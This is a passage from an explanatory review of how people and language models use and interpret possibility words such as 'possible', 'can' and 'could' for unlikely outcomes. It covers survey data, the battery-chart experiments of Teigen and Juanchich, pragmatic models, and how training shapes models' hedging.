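# Possibility Words for Unlikely Outcomes: How Language Models Use Them and How Readers Hear Them

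## Possibility words and two ways of testing what they mean

A possibility word is a word or phrase, such as "can", "could", "might", "possible" or "would not be surprising", that presents an outcome as possible without stating how likely it is. Possibility words are one type of verbal probability, a class that includes every expression of how likely something is, from "impossible" to "certain". Psychologists and linguists have studied their meaning for decades, and computer scientists have recently begun to do so too. Their findings depend a good deal on how they test it.

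A chart of laptop battery life shows why. It comes from experiments on how people talk about uncertain amounts, including those in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013). The chart shows how long 100 batteries from an invented computer brand lasted, to the nearest half hour. The times run from 1.5 to 3.5 hours. Ten batteries lasted 1.5 hours, about half lasted 2.5, and five lasted 3.5, which leaves roughly 35 for 2 and 3 hours together. The most frequent value, 2.5 hours, is the modal outcome, and the values at the two ends, 1.5 and 3.5 hours, are tail outcomes.

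Now someone looks at the chart and says that the battery "can last 3.5 hours". That is true, but only five batteries in a hundred last that long, and a buyer who hears the sentence without seeing the chart can't know this.

### The two tasks

The older way to test what a possibility word means is the how-likely task. A researcher gives people a sentence such as "It is possible that the battery will last 2 hours" and asks how probable that outcome is, from 0 to 100%. Usually people aren't shown a chart, so they have to answer from the word itself and what they already believe about batteries.

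The which-outcome task reverses this. People first see the chart, then complete the sentence "It is possible that the battery will last ... hours" with the number that seems most fitting. They don't have to think of a percentage, because the researcher reads it off the chart afterwards. An answer of 3.5 corresponds to 5%, and an answer of 2.5 to about 50%.

People asked what percentage "possible" means tend to answer near the middle of the scale, while people asked to fill the gap with a duration often write the longest one. Researchers call this pull towards the ends of the range the extremity effect. If "possible" had one fixed numerical meaning, the two tasks would agree. Someone who takes it to mean about 50% would write 2.5 hours, and the answer "about 5%" would come from someone who writes 3.5.

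Juanchich and colleagues suggest that the two questions lead people to imagine different sets of outcomes. Someone asked for a percentage may imagine only two, that the battery lasts 3 hours or that it doesn't, and with little else to go on, the middle of the scale is a reasonable answer. When people see five bars, they have five outcomes in mind and choose the one the word fits best.

In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture on his career, the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2025) describes a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one prize of $1,000. It sounds natural to say that winning the $1,000 is "possible" and also that it is "almost impossible", though both phrases describe the same one-in-a-thousand chance. Any table that gave each phrase its own number would have to give these two very different numbers.

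The number in the sentence is also ambiguous. "Last 3.5 hours" could mean exactly 3.5, at least 3.5 or at most 3.5. No battery in the chart lasted longer than 3.5 hours, so the first two readings both give 5%, while "at most" gives 100%. At 1.5 hours, the bottom of the chart, "exactly" and "at most" both cover ten batteries, while "at least" covers all of them. So a reader who gives a high percentage for "the battery can last 3.5 hours" may have misjudged the chance, or may have read the sentence as "up to 3.5 hours" and answered that question correctly.

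Both tasks have critics. In *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*, van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022) object that asking for percentages makes people reflect on what words mean, which they don't do when they talk, and may lead them to draw distinctions they otherwise wouldn't. They instead show people a vase of red and black marbles and let them describe the chance of drawing a red one in their own words.

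The which-outcome task has the opposite weakness, since the researcher supplies the word. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes*, point out that a preference for extreme values might be a reaction to the given phrase and not a general habit of prediction. The chart might also push people toward answers they wouldn't otherwise give. This is a fair worry for "certain", because no single bar comes near 100% and a person might reinterpret the question as one about the minimum. It is less of a concern for "possible", because anyone who believes the word means 50% can choose a bar of about that height.

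### What the word means and what a listener adds

Many current theories hold that "it is possible that x" is literally true whenever the probability of x is above zero, which van Tiel and colleagues write as P(x) > 0. All five durations on the battery chart have a probability above zero, so each would make the unfinished sentence true. The which-outcome task records which of these five true endings people prefer.

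Listeners infer more from the word than this. The linguist Laurence Horn's *Some reflections on scalar strength* lists "possible, likely, certain" as a scale on which each stronger word entails the weaker ones, so whatever is certain is also possible. But a helpful speaker who knew that something was certain would normally say so, and a listener who hears "possible" therefore concludes "not certain". Linguists call this kind of conclusion an implicature, and they recognise it by checking whether the speaker can take it back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "some athletes smoke", to which one can add "indeed, all do" without contradiction. Similarly, "It is possible that the battery will last at least 1.5 hours; indeed, it is certain" is a little odd but not contradictory, whereas "It is possible, and there is no chance of it" is a contradiction.

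This kind of reasoning can shift a word towards one part of the probability scale without changing its definition. Van Tiel and colleagues model this mathematically, and a simplified version with two phrases shows how it works. In this version, "possible" is true at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, and "a good chance" is true when the event is more likely than not, from 51 to 100. A listener who takes the phrases literally and knows nothing else gives equal probability to each percentage that fits, which is 1/100 after "possible" and 1/50 after "a good chance". A speaker who knows the chance is 80% therefore does better to say "a good chance", because the listener then gives 80% twice as much probability.

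In the model, the probability that the speaker picks a phrase is proportional to how easily the phrase comes to mind, multiplied by the λ-th power of the listener's probability of guessing the right value. When both phrases are true and come to mind equally easily, the speaker says "a good chance" two times in three if λ is 1, and four times in five if λ is 2. At 5%, only "possible" is true, so the speaker says that. As a result, the speaker uses "possible" mostly for probabilities in the lower half of the scale.

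On a rival view, the narrowing is part of the phrase's meaning. Each phrase has a prototype, the percentage it fits best, and a sentence using the phrase becomes less true as the actual chance moves away from that percentage. Van Tiel and colleagues write the degree of truth as exp(−((t − p)/d)²), where t is the actual chance, p is the prototype and d is how tolerant the phrase is. For illustration, if "possible" had a prototype of 40% and a tolerance of 20, a sentence using it would be fully true at 40%, true to degree 0.78 at 50%, and to degree 0.05 at 5%.

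On those figures, 2.5 hours is by far the best way to finish the battery sentence, and 3.5 makes it nearly false. The threshold account is consistent with an answer of 3.5, but it has to explain why people who see the word by itself think of numbers so far above zero.

A listener may infer that the outcome is not certain and also that it is worth mentioning. The speaker had five durations to choose from and presumably had a reason to name 3.5 hours. Perhaps it is the longest the battery will last, or perhaps the listener has a long flight ahead. Teigen's review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* says that, with amounts, such phrases highlight a location on the outcome scale instead of characterising a probability. A buyer could also infer that 3.5 hours is a realistic prospect, which the literal meaning neither supports nor rules out.

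Possibility words also have directionality, meaning that they draw attention either to the outcome happening or to its not happening. "It is possible that the battery will last 3 hours" draws attention to the battery lasting, while "it is not certain that the battery will last 3 hours" draws attention to its running out. *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) warns against confusing directionality with the level of probability, since "there is a small chance" is positive though the chance is low, and "not quite sure" is negative though the chance may be high. Teigen describes testing directionality by having people continue the sentence after "because" and seeing whether they give reasons for or against the outcome.

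### A chance, an amount or a doubt

"The battery might fail during the flight" is about the chance of an event. One can ask for that chance as a percentage and later compare it with how often such batteries fail.

"The battery can last 3.5 hours" refers to a point in a range of amounts. Asking for a percentage is awkward here, because the speaker may have chosen "can" to mark the top of the range, not to express a chance. Juanchich and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that attempts to translate verbal probabilities into numbers, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's official scale, rest on the tacit assumption that events are yes-or-no.

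Possibility words can also express doubt about a factual answer. Suppose somebody asks in which year the laptop went on sale, and the reply is "possibly 2019". That reply is already either right or wrong. "Possibly" is a hedge, wording that weakens the speaker's commitment to a statement. Testing whether a speaker hedges well means collecting many hedged answers and counting how many were right. The standard is calibration, the agreement between the confidence a speaker expresses and how often the speaker is right. Of the answers given with 45% confidence, about 45 in 100 should be correct.

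The adjective "possible" and the adverb "possibly" behave differently in English. "It is possible that the battery will last 3 hours and it is possible that it will not" sounds sensible, but "Possibly the battery will last 3 hours and possibly it will not" sounds worse. *Strengthened, and weakened, by belief*, a linguistics paper, contrasts the two patterns and likens the second to a speaker expressing two conflicting beliefs. If that intuition is right, the adjective can describe how things stand, while the adverb is closer to a tentative assertion. This does not settle much for "could" and "might", which people use freely for both purposes. Someone who says "The battery could last 3.5 hours" may be reading the chart or trying to remember a review.

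Hedges don't always reflect doubt, either. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) give the example "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", which a polite speaker can say even when quite sure that the reader misunderstood. People also hedge to avoid blame if they turn out to be wrong.

The research divides along these distinctions. Most studies of people concern chances and amounts, while most studies of language models, the programs behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT, concern doubt about factual answers. Ulmer and colleagues collected 53 publications since 2022 on how models put their confidence into words or numbers. One exception is *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), which distinguishes how models interpret verbal probabilities from whether their stated confidence tracks their accuracy, and tests the first with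 what is in effect a how-likely task. The prompt contains a single word and a request for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the event it describes will happen, with no battery or range of outcomes.

Some researchers use numbers from one kind of study in another. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compile a table of the numbers that people attach to 115 phrases and use it to score a model's answers to factual and mathematical questions. They measure the model's doubt in an answer by subtracting the table's value for each uncertainty phrase from one and averaging the results. An answer with one phrase at 0.4 and another at 0.7 would score 0.45.

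They then drop the human values and fit new ones to how often answers with each phrase turn out correct. This makes sense for catching wrong answers. But the new number for "possible" depends on how often one model's answers are right, and it doesn't show whether that model would write "can last 3.5 hours" when only five batteries in a hundred last that long.

### Where a language model's words come from

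A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. They then train it on examples of good replies, and after that on human preferences, typically judgments about which of two replies is better. Ulmer and colleagues look at each of these stages for influences on how models express uncertainty.

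The first stage gives a reason to expect models to share human habits. If people write "can" when they have the top of a range in mind, a program that has learned to continue human text could well do the same. This inference is uncertain, though, because a sentence like "the battery can last 3.5 hours" is common enough in ordinary writing but seldom appears beside a chart like the one with the five batteries. A model could therefore learn the phrase without learning how rare the outcome was.

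In the later stages of training, a model will learn to leave hedges out if the people who compare replies prefer confident ones, but if they reward caution, it may learn to put "may" and "could" in front of things that are close to certain. Human usage and the raters' preferences could also both influence the same model, with "can" following human usage in a sentence about battery life and "possibly" following the raters' preferences in a sentence about a date. To separate the two influences, a test would have to show the model the whole range of outcomes, as the which-outcome task does for people, and compare its wording before and after preference training.

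## Surveys that turn possibility words into numbers

Researchers have run the how-likely task since the 1960s, and it supplies most of the human numbers available for comparison with language models. An early study, *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities* (Lichtenstein and Newman, 1967), collected estimates for 41 words and phrases from 188 people. The answers were reasonably consistent, but the estimates for phrases that look like opposites did not add up to 100%. "Quite likely" came out at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%.

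Later surveys mostly kept this design and published an average for each phrase. The average is a fair guide to what a reader will understand by many of these words, but a poor guide for "possible".

### Two readings of "possible"

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) compiles the averages from 20 studies of 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. Although the studies differed in their instructions and question formats, the averages for most expressions varied only modestly. Mosteller and Youtz also found, as a rule of thumb, that adding a word like "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale. If "likely" means 72%, "very likely" should mean about 86%.

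They named "possible" as an exception, because different people gave it distinctly different meanings.

*Numerical Meanings of Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 2006), the archived version of the dataset, describes a new survey of science writers that provided some of Mosteller and Youtz's data. They approached 637 science writers in Canada and the United States, all members of the National Association of Science Writers, and 238 replied. For each expression, these writers gave a percentage and the lowest and highest percentages they thought their readers would give. Half saw the expressions in each group ordered from high probability to low, and the other half saw them ordered from low to high, so that any effect of order would show up.

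In *Variability in the interpretation of probability phrases used in Dutch news articles*, Willems, Albers and Smeets attribute the disagreement over "possible" to two readings of the word, an explanation they take from Mosteller and Youtz. Some respondents read it literally and said it could stand for any percentage between 0 and 100, while others associated it with events that hardly ever happen, as in "barely possible".

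When asked for a single number, people who think "possible" covers the whole scale have a good reason to write 50, while those who think of rare events write something small. (In the table of human values that Duan and colleagues compiled, "barely possible" is 13%.) So the answers should gather in two clusters, one near 50% and one towards zero. The first cluster is easy to misread, because people who write 50 for this reason don't mean that the outcome is as likely as not.

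An average hides how much readers disagree. Suppose half the readers of a sentence take "possible" to mean 5% and the other half take it to mean 50%. The average is 27.5%, which is 22.5 points away from every reader's interpretation.

The average also depends on how many readers belong to each group. If a share s of the readers says 50% and the rest say 5%, the average is 5 + 45s percent. It is about 42% when the upper group makes up 82% of readers, and about 46% when it makes up 91%. Two surveys could therefore produce different averages even if readers in both had the same two meanings in mind. The median, or middle answer, would be 50% in both surveys. If the lower group became the majority, the median would drop to 5%.

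### Why published averages for "possible" disagree

Published averages for "possible" differ by about this much. A changing mix of readers is one possible reason, but some of the figures also measure different things.

Ulmer and colleagues give an average of 42% for "possible", with a range from 17% to 89%. They cite Mosteller and Youtz's review, in which people read the word and gave a number, and van Tiel and colleagues' experiment, in which people saw the proportions of marbles in a vase and supplied a word. A figure from the experiment therefore describes the chances at which speakers say "possible", which may differ from the chance a reader understands by it.

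Duan and colleagues list "possible" twice, at 46.4% with a count of 2,663 and, under the label "Possible (again?)", at 52% with a count of 447. They took their values from studies with different answer formats and converted them to one scale. Where a study reported ranges, they used the midpoint, so 55 to 85% for "likely" became 70%. Another study used ratings from 1 to 7, which they spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A rating of 4 therefore became 50%, even if the person who gave it would have written a different percentage. They also included Lichtenstein and Newman's survey as well as a meta-analysis that contains it, so some answers may count twice.

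*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, by Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of separate studies. They started with 181 publications and kept 21 articles from 1967 to 2018. The samples were small, with a median of 70 people, and mostly students. About half of the studies presented the phrases in a neutral context, and seven used a medical one. Vogel and colleagues analysed the 35 expressions that at least four studies had covered. "Possible" had the most entries, with 22, compared with 19 for "probable" and 18 for "likely".

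The meta-analysis used a random-effects model, which allows the true average to vary from study to study and estimates the centre of those averages. For 29 of the 35 expressions, including "possible", the studies differed by more than chance would explain. More studies of the same kind would make the estimate of the centre more precise but would not remove these differences.

The studies agreed more closely on the longer phrase "reasonably possible". Their results differed by no more than chance could explain, and the average was 62%. "Perhaps" averaged 50%, with a standard error of 3.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43 to 57%. This interval shows how precisely the average is known. Individual readers' interpretations can be much further apart.

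Numbers also change when one paper takes them from another. Duan and colleagues list "reasonably possible" at 50%, twelve points below the average in the meta-analysis they drew on. A difference of a few points between two published values for "possible" is therefore weak evidence that the two groups surveyed understood the word differently.

### What 5,174 people answered

The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski ran a survey as an online quiz and made the answers public in 2026. His dataset, CAPphrase (short for Comparative and Absolute Probability phrase dataset), has answers from 5,174 people. The largest open dataset he had found before then covered just over a hundred, he writes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*.

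The quiz first showed people ten pairs of phrases and asked, for example, "Which conveys a higher probability: Likely or Probable?" It then asked them for a percentage from 0 to 100 for each of 19 phrases, in random order. "Possible" on its own was not among them, but "could happen", "might happen", "may happen" and "realistic possibility" were. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated these figures from the public data:

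| Phrase | Mean (%) | Median (%) | Standard deviation | 10th to 90th percentile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 19.0 | 20 | 11.3 | 5–30 |
| Could happen | 39.7 | 40 | 18.2 | 15–60 |
| Might happen | 40.0 | 40 | 17.7 | 15–60 |
| May happen | 41.9 | 40 | 17.0 | 20–60 |
| About even | 50.0 | 50 | 3.7 | 50–50 |
| Realistic possibility | 57.0 | 60 | 20.5 | 25–80 |
| Likely | 72.6 | 75 | 10.3 | 60–85 |

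The four possibility phrases have the largest standard deviations of the 19 phrases, meaning their answers spread most widely around the mean. Thimons used every answer. Kucharski writes in *CAPphrase* that for his own analysis he removed answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's mean, to exclude people who had misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". This removes no answers for "could happen" or the other three possibility phrases, because four standard deviations above or below their means is off the scale.

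"Realistic possibility" has the widest spread of all. The official British definition is 40 to 50%, but the median answer was 60%, and a quarter of the respondents put it below 40%. Answers for "real possibility" also varied widely. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports that most of the 1,700 people surveyed by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin placed it between about 20 and 80%.

The table also allows a rough check on the two clusters, and it suggests that few people took "could happen" to mean a rare event. The 10th percentile is 15%, so at most one answer in ten was lower than that. The mean and median are also almost equal, whereas a large cluster of answers near zero would normally pull the mean below the median.

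Willems and colleagues tested the Dutch equivalent of "possible" with 881 native speakers, who read sentences like "It is possible that this plan succeeds" and used a slider to give the probability that the plan succeeds. The answers ran from about 20 to 70%, with a peak near 50% and a long tail towards the low end. "Could happen" isn't the same phrase as "possible", and a Dutch word may differ from its English translation, so neither result overturns what Mosteller and Youtz found. Still, people who think of rare events seem to be a minority in both surveys.

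Neither sample represents the general public. Of Kucharski's respondents, 77% had English as their first language, most of those who named a country lived in Britain or the United States, and many were highly educated. Willems and colleagues recruited through Twitter and the mailing lists of statistical societies. But background seems to matter little. Other things being equal, Americans' estimates were only about 1.03 times as high as those of British respondents, and in the Dutch survey the averages of statisticians and other people never differed by more than four points. The statisticians also agreed no more than other people on "possible", which suggests that experience with probabilities doesn't make people agree on these words.

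#### Rounding and second thoughts

More than half of the percentages in CAPphrase were multiples of 10, and almost a third ended in 5. One person in five rounded every answer. The gap between the published averages of 42% and 46% is therefore smaller than the steps many people use when they answer.

People's percentages also sometimes conflict with their own comparisons. *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), an analysis that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote without human direction, compares each person's choices between two phrases with the percentages they gave later. When a person's percentages for the two phrases were more than 40 points apart, the choice agreed with them 99% of the time. When they were less than 5 points apart, it agreed only 73% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Claude left out pairs that a person had given the same percentage, since neither choice would be wrong.

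A person who writes 40% for one phrase and 43% for another may well have ranked them the other way round a few minutes earlier. Each percentage seems to be a rough choice from a range of values the person would accept.

The order of the phrases varies much less than the numbers people give them. Claude worked out the order from the choices alone, using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each phrase a strength based on how often people choose it over others. If two phrases have strengths a and b, the chance that a random respondent picks the first as the more probable is 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b))). Equal strengths give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The rank correlation between this order and the order of the median percentages was 0.995, where 1 would be a perfect match.

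"Could happen" and "might happen" are practically tied in this model, at 51 to 49, and "could happen" ranks above "unlikely" with a probability of 88%. This is a problem for anyone describing an unlikely outcome. If a battery lasts 3.5 hours in five cases out of a hundred, it is true both that it "could" last that long and that it is "unlikely" to, but most people would take "could" to express the higher chance.

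### How the event changes the number

When a survey puts a phrase in a sentence, people's answers also reflect what they believe about the event. Willems and colleagues borrow an example from Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), who compared "It is likely that it will rain in Manchester, England, next June" with the same sentence about Barcelona. People would probably give Manchester the higher number because they expect more rain there. Weber and Hilton (1990) confirmed that the base rate people expect, or how often they think the event usually happens, affects how they interpret the phrase.

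Suppose, for example, that "possible" by itself suggests 40% to a reader, and that she averages this with the probability she already expected. She would answer 50% for an event she had thought 60% likely, and 25% for one she had thought 10% likely. The two answers are 25 points apart, though she understood the word the same way both times.

Leaving the event out doesn't fully solve the problem, because people may imagine their own. Some of the spread for "could happen" in CAPphrase may come from people imagining different events.

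Willems and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with twelve deliberately neutral sentences about an unnamed plan, hotel or team. But the average for the same phrase still differed by as much as 20 points between sentences, mostly for phrases in the 30 to 80% range, which includes "possible". Some of this is chance, since only about 73 people saw each combination of phrase and sentence. No sentence raised or lowered the averages across all phrases, and Willems and colleagues conclude that strong base-rate effects were probably absent. The 20 points are therefore better taken as the largest variation among neutral sentences than as the size of the base-rate effect.

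The severity of an outcome also affects the number people assign to a possibility word. This effect is hard to separate from that of the base rate, because serious illnesses are often rarer than mild ones. A reader might lower the number for a serious illness because it is rare and raise it because it is serious, so a survey that ignored base rates could find no difference. Ulmer and colleagues cite several studies that controlled for base rates, including Weber and Hilton's and a later one by Harris and Corner (2011). In these studies, people took the same expression to mean a higher chance when the consequences were more severe. In one experiment, people thought deafness was more likely than insomnia when both were "possible", although the two conditions were equally common. Ulmer and colleagues report the direction of the effect but not its size in percentage points.

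One explanation is politeness. A doctor who says that deafness is "possible" may be softening bad news, and a patient who suspects this will assume that the real chance is higher. The doctor has less reason to soften news about insomnia. Speakers do seem to hedge more when the consequences are serious, so the patient's correction isn't unreasonable in general, but it leads the patient to overestimate the risk when the doctor said "possible" only because the chance was small.

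Two of the Dutch sentences also described unwelcome outcomes, a strike and a fully booked hotel. Willems and colleagues found no systematic difference between these and the ten pleasant ones. But a full hotel is a minor nuisance, so the result is weak evidence about illnesses.

### The outcome comes with the question

In all of these surveys, the researcher either decides what the phrase refers to or leaves it open. Participants never choose an outcome and call it possible.

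A median of 40% for "could happen" therefore doesn't mean that people use the phrase for things with a 40% chance. One salesperson might always name the longest time on the battery chart and say that the battery "could last 3.5 hours", which has a 5% chance. Another might always name the most common time and say that it "could last 2.5 hours", which has about a 50% chance. A customer who has never seen the chart might answer 40% in both cases, so even a large survey of such customers wouldn't show which salesperson is more typical.

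The science writers in Mosteller and Youtz's survey came closest to being asked about their own usage, because they choose such words in their work and also had to guess how their readers would interpret them. But they too were given only a list of phrases, with no range of outcomes to choose from.

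## Experiments on which outcomes people call possible

In a which-outcome task, people see the whole range of outcomes and decide which one to call possible. The idea grew out of a puzzle about the word "can". Teigen recalls a study of how people explain risks in ordinary conversation. Textbooks define risk as an outcome's severity multiplied by its probability, but when people explained why mountain climbing or drinking is risky, fewer than 10 to 15% of their explanations mentioned probability or frequency. Instead, they said things like "you can fall and be killed".

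"Can" was missing from the lists that translate words into numbers, and it seemed to fit every degree of risk, so asking people what percentage it meant was unlikely to help much. Teigen instead began to ask which value people would put after "can".

### "Can" and "will"

Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, showed people how much products such as laptop batteries varied and asked them for natural sentences with "can" or "will". People wrote that a battery "will" last 1.5 or 2.5 hours and that it "can" last 3.5 hours. They did the same for good and bad characteristics, so they weren't just trying to make the product sound good.

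They also added different qualifiers, mostly "at least" or "about" with "will" and "up to" with "can". Teigen and Filkuková found the same pairing in a large collection of Norwegian text, where "can" often occurred with "up to" and "will" with "at least" (reported in Juanchich et al., 2013). The people who wrote those texts hadn't seen a chart or been given a sentence to finish, so the experiment alone can't have produced the pairing. It may not hold for every English possibility word, though. Norwegian has a single modal verb, *kunne*, where English has "can", "could", "may" and "might", as Løken notes in *Expressing possibility in English and Norwegian*. A search for *kunne* therefore can't show whether "might" occurs with "up to" as often as "can" does.

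In *Verbal Probabilities*, Teigen, Juanchich and Filkuková (2014) tested the phrases that earlier surveys had usually covered. People completed sentences containing "certain" with low values and those containing "possible" with high ones. They also chose values at the top of the range for "a chance", and at the top or middle for "not certain". "A chance" and "not certain" have opposite directionality, yet people used both for the maximum, so directionality doesn't seem to determine which end they choose.

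Teigen got a similar result when he gave his lottery question to a class of students. He asked them to finish "it is possible to win", and 80% wrote $1,000, although a ticket was ten times as likely to win $100. He then asked them to finish "it is almost impossible to win", and they smiled and wrote $1,000 again.

### Which end of the range

The value people pick isn't always the largest number. In one of the 2014 experiments, people measured speed by the time something takes, so they described the greatest speed with a small number. The same experiment also covered the rent for a flat, as Juanchich and colleagues describe in their 2023 paper. The prices were the same for all participants, and only the listener's interest differed. Participants talking to someone thinking of letting a flat named the highest price, while most of those talking to someone looking for a flat named the lowest.

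This makes a general preference for big numbers an unlikely explanation. It also means that a number given with "can" may be at either end of the range, and a listener who doesn't know what the speaker had in mind could guess wrong. "A flat here can cost £900" is a warning to a tenant if £900 is the top of the range and an encouragement if it is the bottom.

What the listener wants doesn't seem to explain which end of the range speakers name. People also chose the maximum when asked how far a pair of jeans would shrink in the wash, an outcome few buyers want.

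### Five experiments on "possible"

Juanchich and colleagues (2013) tested several explanations of the effect one by one. Before the experiments, 43 Norwegian psychology students did a how-likely task with the sentence "It is possible that the laptop battery will last 3 hours". Their average answer was 52.6%, and only one student answered 10%.

In the first experiment, 50 people recruited online saw charts for the battery, the jeans and a slimming diet. For each product, they completed one sentence containing "possible" and one containing "certain". Between 73% and 77% chose the maximum for "possible", and between 76% and 80% chose the minimum for "certain". On the battery chart, the maximum was a duration that only five batteries in a hundred had reached.

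#### Is it because the maximum is rare?

On a bell-shaped chart, the longest duration is both extreme and rare, so people might be choosing it for either reason. To separate these reasons, the second experiment showed 59 Norwegian students charts that rose or fell steadily. On the rising battery chart, 5% of batteries lasted 1.5 hours and 40% lasted 3.5 hours. The falling chart reversed these percentages. If "possible" suggested a rare outcome, people with the rising chart should have chosen 1.5 hours. About one in ten did, while 87% chose 3.5 hours. With the falling chart, 93% chose 3.5 hours.

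So nearly everyone wrote the same sentence for a 40% chance as for a 5% chance. Someone who hears "it is possible that the battery will last 3.5 hours" can't tell from the wording which chart the speaker saw.

The third experiment used U-shaped charts, with tall bars at both ends and short ones between them. Its 102 British students each saw only "possible" or only "certain", in case people had exaggerated the difference between the two when both were on the page. These are the answers for "possible" in the second and third experiments, averaged over four stories in each:

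| Shape of the chart | Lowest value (%) | Value in between (%) | Highest value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising (highest value commonest) | 17.7 | 5.0 | 77.5 |
| Falling (lowest value commonest) | 5.2 | 6.1 | 88.8 |
| U-shaped, highest value commonest | 7.7 | 1.9 | 90.4 |
| U-shaped, lowest value commonest | 39.0 | 7.0 | 54.0 |

Rarity doesn't explain the preference for the maximum, though frequency had some influence. When the lowest value was the most common on a U-shaped chart, 39% of answers named it, and only a small majority named the maximum. If anything, people were more likely to choose an extreme value when it was common.

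One of the stories was about made-up things called "shmulps", which have between one and four "glomps". The results were much the same as for batteries, with 56% or 88% of people choosing the maximum, depending on the chart. People had no reason to want more or fewer glomps, so the effect doesn't depend on the maximum being good or bad.

#### What happens without a scale

The fourth experiment, with 98 students, included outcomes that have no highest or lowest value, such as colours. In one story, a man has won a car from a collection that is 5% white, 10% red, 20% grey and 65% black. Of the people asked to finish the sentence "It is possible that...", 84% named black. Across all four stories, 84% of answers named the most common category, 10% the rarest and 5% one in between.

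Here people did use "possible" for an outcome with a fairly high chance, 60 to 70%. That is above the 40 to 50% that surveys usually find, but closer to it than the 5% on the battery chart. The surveys don't explain why almost nobody used "possible" for the middle categories, since a 20 or 30% chance is about as close to 40 or 50% as a 60 or 70% chance is.

"Entirely possible" changed the pattern. The most common category still got 72% of the answers, but the rarest got 25%. Juanchich and colleagues suggest that this more emphatic phrase suits a rare outcome that the listener shouldn't overlook. With "not certain", the rarest category got 37%. Only 32 to 34 people responded to each phrase, so these percentages are approximate. Still, possibility words shouldn't all be treated alike, because adding one adverb may make people more likely to use a phrase for the rarest outcome.

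#### Numbers in place of words

The fifth experiment returned to the bell-shaped charts and replaced the words with percentages. For "there is around a 50% chance that the battery will last ... hours", 97% of people chose a value in the middle, and 92% did so across all four stories. Students had put "possible" at about 50%, but people chose different values from the same chart for "possible" and for "around a 50% chance".

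When the phrase was "around 10%", two thirds of people chose 1.5 hours, which is how long exactly ten in a hundred batteries had lasted, and only 13% chose 3.5 hours. People seem to have looked for the bar that matched the percentage. In a story about letters from Norway to the United States, however, the fastest and slowest deliveries were equally rare, at one letter in ten each, and 80% of people chose the slowest. Numbers made people attend to frequency, but when two answers were equally frequent, some preference for the highest value remained.

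### "Up to 3.5 hours"

People in the first experiment could also add "at least", "around", "exactly" or "up to" to their sentences. When they added one to a sentence about the battery with "possible", they chose "up to" 72% of the time and "exactly" only 4% of the time, even though the chart gave the exact frequency of every duration. With "certain", they chose "at least" 79% of the time.

Perhaps, then, people mean 3.5 hours as a boundary rather than a point. The battery chart shows how this could work, and also that "up to" is more complicated than it looks.

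If the sentence means exactly 3.5 hours, nothing favours that value, because "possible" is equally true of all five durations.

If the number means "at least", the chance for 3.5 hours is still 5% and all five durations still make a true sentence, but they aren't equally informative. As Juanchich and colleagues point out, a battery that lasts 3 hours has already lasted 1.5. So if it is possible for the battery to last at least 3.5 hours, it is also possible for it to last at least 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5. The sentence with 2.5 leaves open whether any battery reaches 3. A speaker who wants to say as much as possible in one sentence should therefore choose 3.5, the maximum.

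By the same reasoning, "certain" applies only to the minimum duration on the chart, 1.5 hours. All hundred batteries lasted at least that long, but only 90 lasted at least 2 hours.

Reading "up to" as "at most" works less well. Every battery lasted at most 3.5 hours, so a speaker who meant this should say "certain" rather than "possible". The most informative sentence of the form "it is possible that the battery will last at most ... hours" would use 1.5, which is at the opposite end of the chart from 3.5. When people write "it is possible that the battery will last up to 3.5 hours", they are therefore probably describing the whole set of possibilities, in which some batteries last 3.5 hours and none last longer. A buyer can learn the limit from this sentence, but not how many batteries reach it.

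This account fits several of the other results. Colours don't imply one another, and without a scale people chose the most common category. With rents, the implication depends on who is listening. An owner who can get £900 can also get £800, so the highest price is more informative to an owner. A tenant who can find a flat for £600 can also find one for £700, so the lowest price is more informative to a tenant. With delivery times, the implication can run in either direction, and people were divided. On one chart in the second experiment, 47% finished "it is possible that a letter will take" with the shortest time and 40% with the longest.

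*Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024) supports this with evidence on "certain," a word from the other end of the probability scale. In a problem about 600 people at risk, most people took "200 lives will be saved" to mean exactly 200. Adding "it is certain that" made 200 a lower limit, so the statement could mean anything from 200 to 600.

There is less direct evidence that listeners treat the number after "possible" as a limit. Juanchich and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with "likely" and the middle value of the chart. When asked what someone meant by "it is likely that the battery will last for 2.5 hours", 70% of participants said "about" 2.5 hours, 21% said "at least" and 9% said "at most". For the jeans, 84% said "about". These results suggest that people don't read every predicted amount as a limit. They don't show how people read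 "possible" with 3.5 hours, because the first experiment of 2013 suggested that the qualifier depends on the phrase.

### When people choose their own words

In all these experiments, the researcher supplied "possible" or "can". The 2023 paper reports that people mostly don't use such a phrase when they choose their own. In its first experiment, 114 British adults saw the charts for batteries and jeans and filled in a phrase and a value in sentences like "It is ... that the battery in a Comfor computer will last for ... hours".

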